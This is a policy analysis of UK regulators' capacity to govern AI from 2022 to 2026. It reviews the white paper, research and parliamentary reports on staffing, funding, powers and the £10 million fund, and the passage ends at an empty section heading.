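# Do UK regulators have the capacity to govern AI? The outside assessments, 2022 to 2026

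## How the UK came to rely on existing regulators, and the first study of their readiness

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Companies that build or use AI answer to the regulators that already supervise them. Sectoral regulators each oversee one industry, such as communications (Ofcom) or finance (the Financial Conduct Authority, FCA). Cross-economy regulators each enforce one area of law, such as data protection (the Information Commissioner's Office, ICO) or equality (the Equality and Human Rights Commission, EHRC), in every industry. Katherine Holden of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, put the total at more than 95 in her evidence for the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023).

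The arrangement depends on existing regulators having the capacity to govern AI, meaning the money, staff and technical skill. Since 2022, research institutes and parliamentary committees have examined whether regulators have this capacity, and most have concluded that many lack it. It is less clear whether money is the main constraint, or whether legal powers, coordination and the design of the system matter more.

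### The 2023 white paper

The UK's policy of relying on existing regulators to govern AI dates from 2018. A House of Lords select committee, whose recommendations the government must answer but need not accept, had concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation" would be inappropriate at that stage and that existing regulators were best placed to judge what their sectors needed. The government agreed. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023) traces this history and finds that regulators then moved at very different speeds. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was publishing a guide to AI audits by 2019, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) produced no guidance on AI between 2018 and 2021.

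Ministers reopened the question in their National AI Strategy of September 2021 and answered it in March 2023 with a white paper, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). They decided against a new AI regulator and, for the time being, against a new law. Instead they asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably and resist attack
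- transparency and explainability, to a degree that suits the risk: people should be able to find out when an organisation is using AI and how the system reaches its decisions
- fairness: a system should not discriminate unfairly or undermine anyone's legal rights
- accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its life
- contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision

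The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to add a statutory duty later, requiring regulators to show that they had taken the principles into account, but kept the option of dropping it if the framework worked without one. A government team would support the regulators. Its jobs included monitoring the whole framework, keeping a register of AI risks across the economy, watching for new developments and looking for risks that fell between regulators' remits. By 2025 the policy had changed to a commitment to legislate (*From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025), but no general AI law has followed.

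The government's case for relying on existing regulators starts from the fact that the danger of an AI system depends on its use. A tool that spots superficial scratches on machinery poses little risk, even inside critical infrastructure. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop needs different treatment from the same technology used in medical diagnosis. The regulators that already supervise hospitals and banks are best able to tell such cases apart, and they also know what a sector loses when it forgoes a useful tool. A new AI regulator would have to build up that knowledge, and would then be instructing firms that already answer to another regulator. Existing law also covers much of what AI does. A discriminatory decision may breach the Equality Act 2010 whether a manager or an algorithm made it.

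Ministers opposed early legislation, citing a warning from Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, that rushed rules could stifle innovation. Statutes can also become obsolete quickly. Roberts and colleagues point to the European Union, whose legislators had to revise their draft AI Act when large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made it outdated. Compliance costs burden small firms most, and 98.8% of digital businesses had fewer than 50 staff in 2019. Parliament could still legislate when a specific gap appeared. Self-driving cars created one, because road safety depends on licensing a human driver.

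This reasoning fits general-purpose models badly because they are not confined to a single sector. The UK government acknowledged that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any one regulator's remit, but it judged specific action premature and asked the central team to monitor the models.

### What a regulator must be able to do

One of the white paper's invented companies, Good AI Recruitment Limited, illustrates what the plan requires. Its software draws up shortlists from application forms and may discriminate against groups that employers have rarely hired in the past.

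A rejected job applicant sees only the rejection, so a regulator that waits for complaints may never hear of a problem with an employer's AI hiring tool. It needs staff who know which tools employers are buying and where those tools tend to go wrong. It is also unclear which regulator is responsible. The government named the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate as bodies that might issue joint guidance. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told the Communications and Digital Committee that the UK has no recruitment or employment regulator to apply the government's AI principles.

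The regulator must then obtain information such as how the software scores applications, what data its developer trained it on, and who applied and who got through. The law determines whether a regulator can demand any of this, and from whom. The recruiter may have bought its model from another company, and Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute told the same committee that many sectoral regulators' remits cover firms that use AI systems but not those that develop them.

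Once specialists have the records, they can test the system. They might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, or compare shortlisting rates between groups after allowing for qualifications. A lawyer then has to decide whether any difference is unlawful. The work can stall because fairness is hard to assess without sensitive personal data about the applicants.

Finally, some regulators can take enforcement action on their own authority, while others have to rely on the courts, which Ostmann thinks limits how quickly they can act.

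A failure at any of these points leaves the biased tool in use, but the remedies differ. If the EHRC has no data scientist, it lacks capacity, and money may help. If no regulator may question the developer, regulators lack powers, meaning what the law lets them do. Hiring will not supply those, and the government noted that a regulator could face a legal challenge if it enforced a principle beyond its remit. If the ICO and the EHRC each assume that the other has the case, or interpret "fairness" differently, the problem is coordination. Ostmann separated the same three needs in his evidence, and the white paper lists regulators' remits, powers and capabilities as distinct barriers. The distinction is easy to lose. In 2017 Lodge and Mennicken, of the London School of Economics, complained that debates about regulation focus on techniques and jurisdictions and neglect capacity.

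The government's remedy for Good AI Recruitment was joint guidance on matters such as bias testing and complaint routes. This would help recruiters that want to comply, but it would do much less to help regulators find those that don't.

The main forum for coordination is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The ICO, Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) founded it in 2020, and the FCA joined in April 2021. Its members study new technology together and advise companies whose products fall under more than one regulator. The EHRC is not a member, so a recruitment case would involve a regulator outside the forum. When the government consulted on its plans in 2022, some respondents wanted the DRCF to coordinate AI regulation generally, while others doubted that it was suitable or thought it would need more capacity. Ministers concluded that it was not designed to do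 all of that coordination.

### Who pays, and who can hire

The four regulators named at the start draw their money from different places, and this affects how quickly each can take on AI specialists.

The FCA charges the firms it regulates, and it makes the fee rules itself after consulting on them each year. Its fees statement gives a funding requirement of £788.9 million for 2026/27. Retained penalties cover £72.4 million of that, leaving firms to pay £716.5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA final regulated fees and levies for 2026/27* (2026). If the FCA hired twenty AI specialists at a cost of £100,000 each, the £2 million bill would be about a quarter of one per cent of its funding requirement, and it could include that amount in the next round of fees.

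Ofcom is also funded largely by fees from the companies it regulates, but the Treasury controls a cap on its spending. Once Ofcom reaches the cap, it needs the government's agreement to grow, even if the industry is willing to pay. The ICO gets most of its income from a fee on organisations that handle personal data, at rates set by ministers, and a government grant covers some of its other duties. The EHRC has no industry to charge, so it depends on a government grant. Ministers have kept that grant frozen, so the money for its twenty specialists would have to come from other work.

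The regulators therefore had very unequal freedom to staff the same new task. The FCA could largely decide its own staffing. Ofcom and the ICO could reassign staff but needed ministers' help for any large expansion. The EHRC was the worst placed, although it enforces the law that a biased recruitment tool is most likely to break.

The white paper did not change this. Regulators were to apply the principles with "the powers and resources available to them", and a £10 million fund came only in 2024. Funding is also not enough on its own. The UK government had evidence that regulators lacked technical expertise mainly because they could not recruit it. They were advertising posts but failing to find suitable candidates in a small market. A regulator with secure income can at least keep advertising or offer higher pay.

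### The Alan Turing Institute's study

The government already knew a good deal about these weaknesses when it settled its policy. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, recommended that every regulator respond to AI in its own field with help from a central assurance body. The committee then wrote to regulators to ask how they were adapting.

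A fuller study, *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022), followed in July 2022. The Office for AI, the government unit responsible for AI policy, commissioned it from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. A working group of regulators convened by the ICO advised throughout.

The researchers wanted to build a survey that could track the AI readiness of every UK regulator. They found that no complete list of regulators existed, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, which summarised the report. They compiled their own, which ranged from the Bank of England and the Civil Aviation Authority to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority and the Farriers Registration Council, which oversees people who shoe horses. They then interviewed staff at large, medium and small regulators from the list and piloted the survey.

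Aitken and colleagues asked whether regulators were ready to regulate other people's AI and to use AI in their own work. Interviewees reported significant gaps in both, at regulators of every size. Many regulators were at an early stage. The researchers identified limited knowledge and skills, weak coordination, leadership problems and tight resources as common obstacles.

Interviewees stressed organisational weakness most. The researchers described this as a lack of "absorptive capacity", an organisation's ability to take in new knowledge about AI, spread it among its staff and change its practices. A regulator that hires two machine-learning experts but isolates them from other staff gains skills but little absorptive capacity. Regulators largely blamed a lack of strong senior leadership, and thought their leaders needed training in the technology and its social effects. They also lacked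 a shared vocabulary, and one interviewee complained that people were "talking about the same thing but in different ways".

The study is evidence of perceptions. The researchers did not set regulators a test, such as auditing a biased model, and their published findings do not estimate the shortfall in staff or money. People who work for regulators also have some reason to describe needs that a bigger budget would meet. But they put much of the blame on their own leadership, which is unlikely to help them win funds, and they gave similar accounts at large and small bodies. The study is good evidence that the problem was widespread, but much weaker evidence of its size or of how far money would solve it.

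The Alan Turing Institute argued that regulators should work together on the difficulties they had in common. It proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub to train staff, build tools, map risks, look for gaps in regulation and help regulators lend one another people and equipment. A small regulator such as the Farriers Registration Council could hardly justify its own team of data scientists, but it could use a shared one. The researchers pointed to PEReN, a French government centre that supplies data science to the regulators of digital platforms. Participation in the hub would be voluntary, and the government would have to help pay for it.

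Gilbert + Tobin reported that regulators unanimously rejected a single AI regulator for the whole economy. They also opposed a resource unit inside government, because it might threaten their independence, and found the existing forums too limited. They favoured a hub hosted by an independent research organisation. The proposal called for a politically independent centre of excellence in AI, which describes the Alan Turing Institute, so the Institute had an interest in the answer. The hub would not have changed regulators' powers, so it could have taught a regulator how to test a recruitment tool but could not have obliged anyone to hand the tool over.

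Eight months later the white paper cited the study and repeated much of its diagnosis. The UK government conceded that some regulators had "limited capacity and access to AI expertise", which risked inconsistent enforcement. It had also reviewed a small group of regulators whose work AI was likely to affect heavily, and found "varied readiness". Some were already among the world's best, and others were asking for help. It found potential gaps among "many, but not all" regulators in technical knowledge, in understanding how several sets of rules apply to one product, and in the ability to spread what they learned. Some regulators had also told ministers that they lacked a legal basis for considering the principles at all.

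Ministers were more hesitant about the remedy. They proposed either a shared pool of experts or closer cooperation between regulators, and consulted on the choice. They also placed the new central functions inside government, at least initially, despite regulators' concerns about their independence. Research on whether key regulators could carry out the framework was still under way, and ministers promised to analyse it within six months of publication. *Artificial intelligence*, an explainer from the Institute for Government think tank, noted in autumn 2023 that the approach relied on every regulator maintaining its own expertise as models improved, and that it was not yet clear whether the central unit would be capable or authoritative enough to support them.

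## The Ada Lovelace Institute and the House of Lords assess the plan, July 2023 to February 2024

Four months after the white paper, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) examined whether the government's plan would protect people in the parts of the economy that regulators barely supervise, and made 18 recommendations to ministers. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up the institute in 2018 and funds it. The institute's researchers held two roundtables, whose participants included staff of Ofcom, the ICO, the EHRC and the AI company DeepMind. They also drew on a national survey of public attitudes and three papers commissioned by the Office for AI, and hired a law firm, AWO, to assess how far existing law would protect people in three hypothetical cases.

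The institute applied three tests to the plan. The first was coverage, or whether the five principles would reach the whole economy. The second was capability, or whether regulators and others who hold AI users to account had the powers and resources to apply the principles. The third was urgency, or whether this would happen soon enough. The institute expected the first version of the framework in mid-2024 and thought that companies would have built risky new models into everyday products by then.

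### Where no regulator is in charge

The plan did worst on coverage. The institute found that "large swathes" of the economy were unregulated or only partly regulated. Even regulated industries have a gap, because there is no employment regulator. An uneven set of bodies oversees schools and the police. Most shops have no direct regulator, and government departments that use AI to administer benefits or detect tax fraud often have none either. By contrast, the well-resourced regulators in finance and pharmaceuticals could plausibly add the principles to the checks they already make.

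AWO's three cases show the difference this makes. In one, an employer uses AI to manage shifts; in another, a lender uses it to analyse an applicant's biometric data before granting a mortgage; and in the last, the Department for Work and Pensions advises benefit claimants through a chatbot. AWO thought a regulator unlikely to prevent harm to the shift worker and very unlikely to prevent harm to the claimant. It rated the chance of preventing harm to the mortgage applicant as medium, because the FCA concentrates on one industry and has strong enforcement powers. The applicant could also complain to the financial ombudsman free of charge, whereas the shift worker might have to bring a civil claim. But the applicant would struggle to discover the harm, because the algorithm's workings are so hard to see.

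Outside industries like finance, enforcement falls to the ICO and the EHRC. AWO thought it unrealistic to expect them to enforce the law thoroughly enough to protect people reliably: "They do not have sufficient powers, resources, or sources of information." It added that they had not always made full use of their powers, and that the ICO takes a light-touch approach to public bodies. These are a law firm's judgements on hypothetical cases, and they do not measure how often real harm goes unpunished. They suggest that a bigger budget would solve only part of the problem. It would let the ICO open more cases, but it would not make anyone responsible for working conditions in general, many of which fall outside both data protection and equality law.

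The institute suggested filling these gaps by extending the remits of existing regulators or creating a "backstop" regulator for everything else. It also proposed piloting an AI ombudsman to help people with complaints in sectors that lack a route to redress and to show regulators where harm was occurring.

### Money, skills and powers

The institute asked ministers to "dramatically increase" the money available to regulators for dealing with harm from AI, naming the EHRC and the ICO in particular. It did not estimate how much they would need, but compared AI with civil nuclear power, aviation, medicines, roads and railways, where safety and public trust are paramount and regulators' annual funding runs to tens of millions of pounds or more. It argued that governing AI would be a task of similar size, whether one regulator did it or many.

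Michael Birtwistle, who contributed to the institute's report, repeated the comparison to peers that autumn. When they asked for a figure, Katherine Holden of techUK accepted tens of millions as a rough estimate, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) of 17 October. The analogy they both relied on shows what the country has been willing to pay for trust in aircraft and medicines, but not how many auditors the ICO needs or what each would do.

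On skills, the institute distinguished regulators that already do a lot of digital work, such as the members of the DRCF, from those with few or no AI specialists. The second group would benefit most from experts shared through the government's central team, and the digital regulators could help to train them. The institute had recommended pooled expertise in 2021, but it now doubted that this would be enough unless the regulators also received significant new money of their own.

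The institute also wanted ministers to consider giving all regulators a common set of powers, including stronger rights to demand information from companies that develop, sell or use AI. Regulators need to inspect an AI system's code, data and underlying infrastructure to audit it, but many have no legal right to do so.

It also wanted regulators to be able to set safety requirements for developers before a product reaches the public. Most regulators look at a technology only when somebody sells or uses it, which works badly for foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other companies build products. Birtwistle gave the peers the example of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which is unusual in being able to look all the way up the supply chain. If a company builds a medical device on a foundation model, the agency can tell the model's developer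 that it must not discriminate in that use, but cannot make the developer correct the same fault for the model's other users.

The institute pointed out that a regulator could satisfy the white paper's proposed duty to have regard to the principles just by stating that it had considered them. It wanted regulators to also report their progress to Parliament against set measures. Under its proposals, developers of foundation models would have reporting duties too, and might have to notify the government when they began a large training run.

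The technology industry agreed that regulators needed more money but questioned whether they needed more powers. Holden called for additional funding, arguing that the government's approach could not succeed if regulators lacked the capacity for their new role. But techUK's members thought that many regulators already had sufficient powers over large language models, and she wanted an in-depth central review of the risks before any powers were added. Birtwistle replied that this was true of perhaps five or six regulators, most of them digital ones, and that dozens of others had no comparable powers. techUK's support for better-funded regulators carries more weight than its caution about their powers, because companies have an obvious interest in limiting those powers.

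The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had recommended a similar review a few weeks earlier, in its interim report on the governance of AI, published on 31 August 2023. The committee found that regulators differed in their capacity to deal with AI. It called for a regulatory gap analysis, a review of which AI uses and harms fall outside the remit or powers of existing regulators. It wanted the review to also consider regulators' resources and capacity, and whether any of them needed new powers to enforce the principles.

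### What ten regulators told the Lords

The strongest evidence on staffing came from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which spent the second half of 2023 on an inquiry into large language models. The committee wrote to ten regulators to ask how they were preparing for the white paper. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, gave their answers as numbers of full-time posts.

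| Regulator | AI governance staff | Data and technical staff | Hiring plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 0 dedicated, though 20 or more contribute | 60 data scientists and machine-learning experts | Recruiting |
| ICO | 9 | "A much larger number" on AI-related issues | Under review |
| EHRC | 0 | 0 data scientists | Wants data scientists but has limited funding |
| CMA | 0 | 9 data scientists, 3 data engineers, 20 technologists | 3 AI specialists, 5 data scientists, 3 data engineers |
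| MHRA (medicines) | 1.5 | 2 data scientists | 3 AI specialists, 14 digital and technology roles |
| Ofqual (examinations) | 0 | A range of data experts | Under review |
| Bank of England, including its banking supervisor | 1.5 | 82 data scientists | None |
| FCA | 3 in its AI lab | 75 or more data scientists | None |
| Solicitors Regulation Authority | 0 | 3 data scientists | Under review |
| Advertising Standards Authority | 0 | 5 data scientists | 2 data scientists |

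Six of the ten regulators had nobody dedicated to AI governance. However, each regulator counted its staff in its own way, and the committee called the overview indicative. Most of the Bank's data scientists work on monetary policy or in banking supervision, and may have little to do with AI in other firms. Ofcom reported no dedicated governance staff, yet the committee judged it relatively well resourced, along with the ICO. The table doesn't show how many people each regulator needs, but it does show how widely their staffing varied. The FCA had more than 75 data scientists and the EHRC had none, although the government expected both to apply the same five principles.

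Four of the regulators gave evidence in person to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 21 November (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Yih-Choung Teh said that Ofcom was "in a pretty good place". It had built up its data science team while preparing for the Online Safety Act, which makes it the regulator of social media and search services. As an independent body, it could set its own salaries, which had helped it recruit people from technology platforms and universities even though they did not match private sector pay. Ofcom's capacity had therefore grown alongside a new law that gave it a defined job, whereas the white paper offered other regulators no such law.

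Stephen Almond of the ICO said it could not compete with companies on pay but attracted good people through its mission. He added that more resources would let it do more, as they would for any public authority. Hayley Fletcher of the CMA sounded equally confident until the chair, Baroness Stowell, reminded her that the CMA's own letter had described a quite limited ability to interrogate AI during investigations. Fletcher agreed that there were limitations but said the CMA had so far had the tools it needed. The exchange is a reason to treat regulators' public assurances with some caution, because an organisation that depends on companies taking it seriously will not readily announce what it cannot do.

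Anna Boaden of the EHRC was much franker, saying that her organisation's budget had not risen in ten years, a real-terms cut she put at about 30%. The EHRC enforces the law partly by bringing or supporting court cases, and she expected AI litigation to cost far more than it could afford. Meanwhile, the burden of proving discrimination falls on the person who suffered it, who may have to understand an algorithm that its own developers cannot fully explain.

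Boaden did not think that the EHRC's powers were insufficient, though she stressed that it had not yet tested them on AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, by contrast, thought the EHRC lacked enforcement powers. The two views can be reconciled, since a right to go to court is of little use to a regulator that cannot pay for the case. The EHRC's more immediate problem was a lack of money, and new powers would have changed little without more funding.

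### A central team that regulators could not see

The white paper had promised help from a central government team, and regulators with few specialists needed it most. Eight months later, the witnesses could not say what form the help would take. Teh understood that officials were working on it and had been talking to them. Asked whether the government was being too slow, Almond said the ICO was "keen to see progress". The department responsible told the committee that the central functions had 23 staff, ten evaluating risk and 13 working on analysis, delivery and coordination between regulators.

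The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called this pace inadequate and blamed the government's priorities. Ministers had allocated £100 million over two years to the AI Safety Institute, which they founded in November 2023 to test advanced models and which has no regulatory powers. The committee asked ministers to prioritise staffing the teams that support regulators and to publish an update on their progress.

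Witnesses also disagreed about whether the central team should be part of government. Holden wanted it to be independent, so that it would survive elections and changes of minister, and Birtwistle saw few disadvantages in that. Almond preferred a team inside government or close to it, because only ministers can propose laws to close the gaps it finds, and they can easily ignore a distant adviser. None of the other regulators at the hearing objected to this. In the Alan Turing Institute's 2022 study, regulators had feared that a resource unit inside government would threaten their independence. However, a team that looks for legal gaps threatens that independence less than one that supplies regulators' experts.

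The committee was concerned about regulators' powers as well as their staffing. The regulators' letters repeatedly mentioned a lack of expertise to carry out technical audits, and gaps in their powers to obtain information from developers and to examine AI in use. Their powers to impose penalties also varied, so the same fault in a language model might bring a serious penalty in one industry and very little in another. The committee recommended giving the main regulators standardised powers to obtain information about AI processes and to carry out technical, empirical and governance audits. It also wanted cross-sector guidance on problems such as accuracy and bias, which no single regulator is responsible for, and sanctions strong enough to deter serious wrongdoing.

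On this question the peers agreed with the Ada Lovelace Institute and not with techUK. Their view was not fully independent of the institute's, since its staff were among the committee's witnesses, but the regulators' letters were separate evidence that supported the same conclusion.

### Expertise and regulatory capture

A shortage of expertise can also lead to regulatory capture, in which rules come to favour a select group of companies over the public. Lobbying is the familiar route, but the committee described a less visible one, in which officials who lack technical knowledge come to rely on a narrow pool of private-sector experts when they write policies and standards. A regulator without its own engineers has to ask outsiders which safety tests are feasible, and the people who know mostly work for the companies it would be testing. Their advice may be honest and still suit their employers.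 For example, a large developer might recommend a test that only large developers can afford, and so keep smaller rivals out of the market.

Several witnesses thought the danger was serious, including Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with its own interest in the rules, warned of a "government-protected cartel" built on speculative claims about AI risk. The committee also cited press reports that large technology companies were funding the salaries of US congressional staff who worked on AI policy.

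None of this shows that a company had captured a British regulator. The committee came closest to a domestic case when it examined Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Safety Institute, who had invested heavily in AI businesses. It found no suggestion of a link between his investments and later changes in policy, and asked only for more openness about how the government handles conflicts of interest. The warning therefore rests on a plausible mechanism and on trends that worried the witnesses.

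The mechanism also complicates efforts to build capacity quickly, because the companies themselves are the obvious places to find experts. The committee wanted more secondments from industry, universities and civil society, and Ofcom had already hired from technology platforms. At the November hearing, Stowell raised the possibility that the companies' view could reach every regulator at once if the central team learned about new technology from the companies and regulators then relied on that team. Almond said he would be "extremely worried if only technology firms had its ear".

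The committee proposed safeguards for both the government department and the regulators. Officials would receive more technical training, invite outside critics to challenge their policies, publish proposed technical standards for consultation and measure how new rules affected competition. This part of the committee's argument also supports permanent, in-house expertise, for a reason that complaints about overstretched regulators usually leave out. Borrowed staff can help a regulator get through its work but may not help it question what the industry tells it.

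### Capacity without heavier regulation

The peers supported the white paper's approach and did not ask for a stricter regime overall. They thought the government had moved too far towards "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". They asked ministers for a more positive vision of large language models, with more support for computing power, skills and university spin-out companies. They opposed an extensive law aimed solely at these models, because the technology was too new and the risk of stifling innovation too great. Their inquiry did not cover wider AI legislation.

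The committee made one large exception for the most powerful models, which it said should face mandatory safety tests, backed by powers to suspend a release or order a recall, because voluntary agreements with a few companies would not last. For everything else, it thought light regulation required capable regulators. A regulator that understands a product can approve it, explain what the law requires or limit its action to the part that causes harm.

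### The government's reply

Michelle Donelan (2024), then the secretary of state for science, sent the government's reply on 17 April. Ministers had already announced a £10 million fund for regulators, four days after the Lords report appeared. The reply was most complete on the central team. Donelan said that a unit to assess AI risks was already at work and that formal arrangements for coordinating regulators would follow. The government had also published initial guidance on the principles and asked key regulators to set out their AI plans by the end of April. The committee had requested an update on staffing, but the reply gave no headcount for the central team. Donelan did report that the AI Safety Institute had recruited 30 technical experts.

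Donelan conceded that the new money would not be a "fix all". The government was exploring ways to give regulators more flexibility on pay and conditions, as its chief scientific adviser had recommended. More flexibility would address a real obstacle, given what Teh had said about Ofcom's freedom to set salaries, but the government had not yet committed to it. The plan also offered nothing specific to the EHRC, which wanted data scientists but had limited funding to hire them.

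The reply was weakest on powers. The Lords committee had asked for standard powers to gather information and conduct audits, and for meaningful sanctions. Donelan promised to work with departments and regulators to review potential gaps in powers and remits, which was close to what the Commons committee had recommended the previous August. More than a year after the white paper, the government had still not finished working out which regulators lacked authority. She also pointed to a digital markets bill that would give the CMA new tools to deal with competition problems in AI. She did not take up the proposal for standard powers across the main regulators, and her answer on making the white paper work did not mention their sanctions.

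It said more about developers. The government's early findings showed that businesses using AI could be responsible for risks that arose during a model's development, which they could neither understand nor control, and that existing law often made it hard to hold the developer to account. Donelan accepted that some binding rules for the most capable models would eventually be necessary, but declined to legislate before the government understood the risks better. On regulatory capture, she described how the AI Safety Institute's research staff declare and manage conflicts of interest. This addressed individuals with something to gain, but not the committee's larger concern that honest officials with too little knowledge would depend on the industry for advice. She proposed no safeguards for regulators.

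The committee published the reply on 2 May. In its announcement, UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*, it demanded more action on copyright and market competition. The headline did not mention regulators' staffing or powers.

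## The £10 million fund and the verdict of MPs, 2024 to 2025

On 6 February 2024, when it responded to the consultation on its white paper, the government announced £10 million to "jumpstart regulators' AI capabilities", the fund that Donelan conceded was no "fix all". The money would train staff and pay for research and practical tools, such as software for examining AI systems, in fields from telecoms to education, according to the government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. That press release led with a combined figure of "over £100 million" for regulators and research. Nearly £90 million of this was for nine research hubs and a partnership with the United States, so the regulators' share was less than a tenth.

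The government admitted that some regulators were "less prepared" than others, as PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators' AI expertise* (2024) noted. The same day, Donelan told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that ministers would "stay on top" of what regulators needed, according to Real World Data Science's *£10m for UK regulators to 'jumpstart' AI capabilities* (2024).

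Ministers also asked the main regulators to publish plans for AI by 30 April, setting out the risks in their fields, the skills they already had and what they would do over the coming year. The plans appeared on 1 May in the UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024). techUK thought that the four members of the DRCF had produced the most comprehensive plans and had the expertise and resources to carry them out. Ministers had settled on £10 million before they read the plans, although the exercise was a good opportunity to find out what each regulator lacked.

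### The Commons committee's report

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee gave the fullest verdict on the fund. Its chair, the Conservative MP Greg Clark, was fairly positive at first. PoliticsHome reported in February that he thought the government had taken up some of the committee's 2023 recommendations, particularly on making sure regulators could respond to threats from AI. Three months later his committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient".

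The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) on 28 May, after a 19-month inquiry that heard from 33 witnesses. A general election was weeks away, so the MPs addressed their recommendations to whoever won it.

The MPs accepted the white paper's basic design. They saw drawbacks in the American approach, which relied on voluntary commitments from developers, and reported criticism that the European Union's was too prescriptive. They thought the UK was entitled to its own approach. They wanted the next government to be ready to pass an AI law, but only if regulators' existing powers and the companies' voluntary commitments proved inadequate. The plan's success would depend heavily on the regulators, and the committee named powers, coordination and resourcing as three factors that would influence whether they could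 deliver it.

By then, ministers had promised the regulatory gap analysis that the committee had recommended in 2023. But even if the analysis showed a need to change a regulator's remit or powers, there was no time left to do so before the election. The MPs asked the next government to carry out the analysis, publish the results and introduce any legislation found to be necessary.

The MPs also expected regulators' responsibilities to overlap. The government had said it would set up a steering committee of officials and key regulators. The MPs wanted this committee to be able to direct regulators where necessary, which would go further than the cooperation the DRCF offers. They also said it should respect regulators' independence, but did not explain how a regulator could take direction and remain independent. They thought the gap analysis should propose practical arrangements such as joint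 investigations and a simpler way to refer cases.

Their firmest language was about resourcing. "The AI challenge can be summed up in a single word: capacity," they wrote.

The evidence behind that sentence was mixed. Ofcom, the ICO, the FCA and the CMA all told the committee that they were well placed to respond to AI in their fields. But Dame Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, said the Treasury had held Ofcom to "a flat cash budget cap" for many years, and that Ofcom had coped by becoming more efficient. A flat cash cap loses value as prices rise, and Ofcom was also taking on broad new powers under the Online Safety Act. Dawes said it would need new resources if ministers asked it to do more on AI. She said Ofcom would reach a limit "at some point", but did not say that a shortage had already stopped it from acting.

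Other witnesses described more immediate problems, but in less detail. The Committee on Standards in Public Life said in March 2024 that some regulators, unnamed in the passage the MPs quoted, had told it that tight budgets limited how fast and how widely they could address AI. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee had reported in February that some regulators appeared to lack the resources for their existing functions, while others had gained responsibilities without matching funding. The peers were examining regulators' performance in general, but their finding matters for AI because a regulator that is behind with its existing work has few people to spare for a new task.

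The four confident regulators were among the best resourced in the country, so others could still have been seriously weak. The EHRC, for example, had told peers a few months earlier that it employed no data scientists. The MPs had good reason to worry about some regulators, but they had no evidence of how much money any regulator needed.

### How much is £10 million?

To support its verdict, the committee calculated that if the government had divided the £10 million equally among the 14 regulators it had asked for plans, each would have received about £714,000. The committee put this at roughly 0.0085% of Microsoft's UK turnover for the year to June 2023, which implies a turnover of about £8.4 billion.

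The figure shows that the companies are far larger than their regulators, but not what regulation costs. Microsoft sells much besides AI, and a regulator's needs depend on how many systems it must examine and how long each examination takes. If Microsoft's sales doubled, the percentage would halve, but the ICO would not need twice as many auditors. Dividing the fund by 14 also makes it look smaller, since the whole £10 million was about 0.12% of the same turnover. An equal split would have made little sense because the FCA, unlike the EHRC, can raise its own fees.

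Staff costs are a better guide to what £714,000 could buy. At £100,000 a year for each specialist, it would have paid for seven people for one year, or three or four over the two years in which the government planned to spend the money. This would have been a big but temporary change for the EHRC, which would then have had to pay the same people from a frozen budget.

The regulators' fund can also be compared with spending on the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), which builds AI tools for departments. The committee cited a National Audit Office estimate that i.AI would need £101 million over five years from 2024–25, or about £20 million a year, and reported that the team was due to grow to 70 people. The fund came to £5 million a year. At i.AI's apparent cost per head, that would pay for about 17 people, little more than one for each of the 14 regulators. This staffing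 estimate is rough because building software and inspecting it may cost different amounts, though both figures are for public teams of AI specialists.

Ministers have also spent more than £10 million on helping a single regulator with a single technology. In April 2025 the Department for Transport gave another £16 million for the Civil Aviation Authority's work on drones, according to the Regulatory Innovation Office (2025), a government unit that helps regulators deal with new technology. The Food Standards Agency received £3 million for its work on novel foods such as meat grown from cells. However, £10 million was an ordinary amount for a programme of regulatory experiments. The Regulatory Innovation Office's *Regulators Pioneer Fund Round 4* records that an earlier fund invested up to £10 million in 14 projects between 2018 and 2020.

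These comparisons support the committee's view that £10 million was small for the task ministers had given regulators across the economy. They do not establish the right amount, and the committee did not propose one. It asked the next government to agree further support with the regulators, on a scale that matched the task.

### The proposal for a levy

The MPs also wanted the next government to consider a one-off or recurring industry levy to supplement or replace taxpayers' money for regulators' work on AI. Microsoft's UK turnover indicates what the industry could afford, since a 0.12% charge on that turnover alone would have raised the entire £10 million.

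The FCA is already funded by fees from the firms it regulates, and the European Medicines Agency combines fees with money from the EU budget. An AI levy would be harder to design, because AI spans many industries and regulators. The committee left open whether ministers should charge only the companies that develop models or also the banks, hospitals and recruiters that use them, and how they should divide the proceeds among regulators with very different needs.

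The EHRC would have had the most to gain from a levy. A levy would do less for Ofcom unless the Treasury also raised Ofcom's spending cap. Only a recurring levy could safely pay for permanent staff, because a one-off charge would have the same weakness as the £10 million fund.

### The new government's answers

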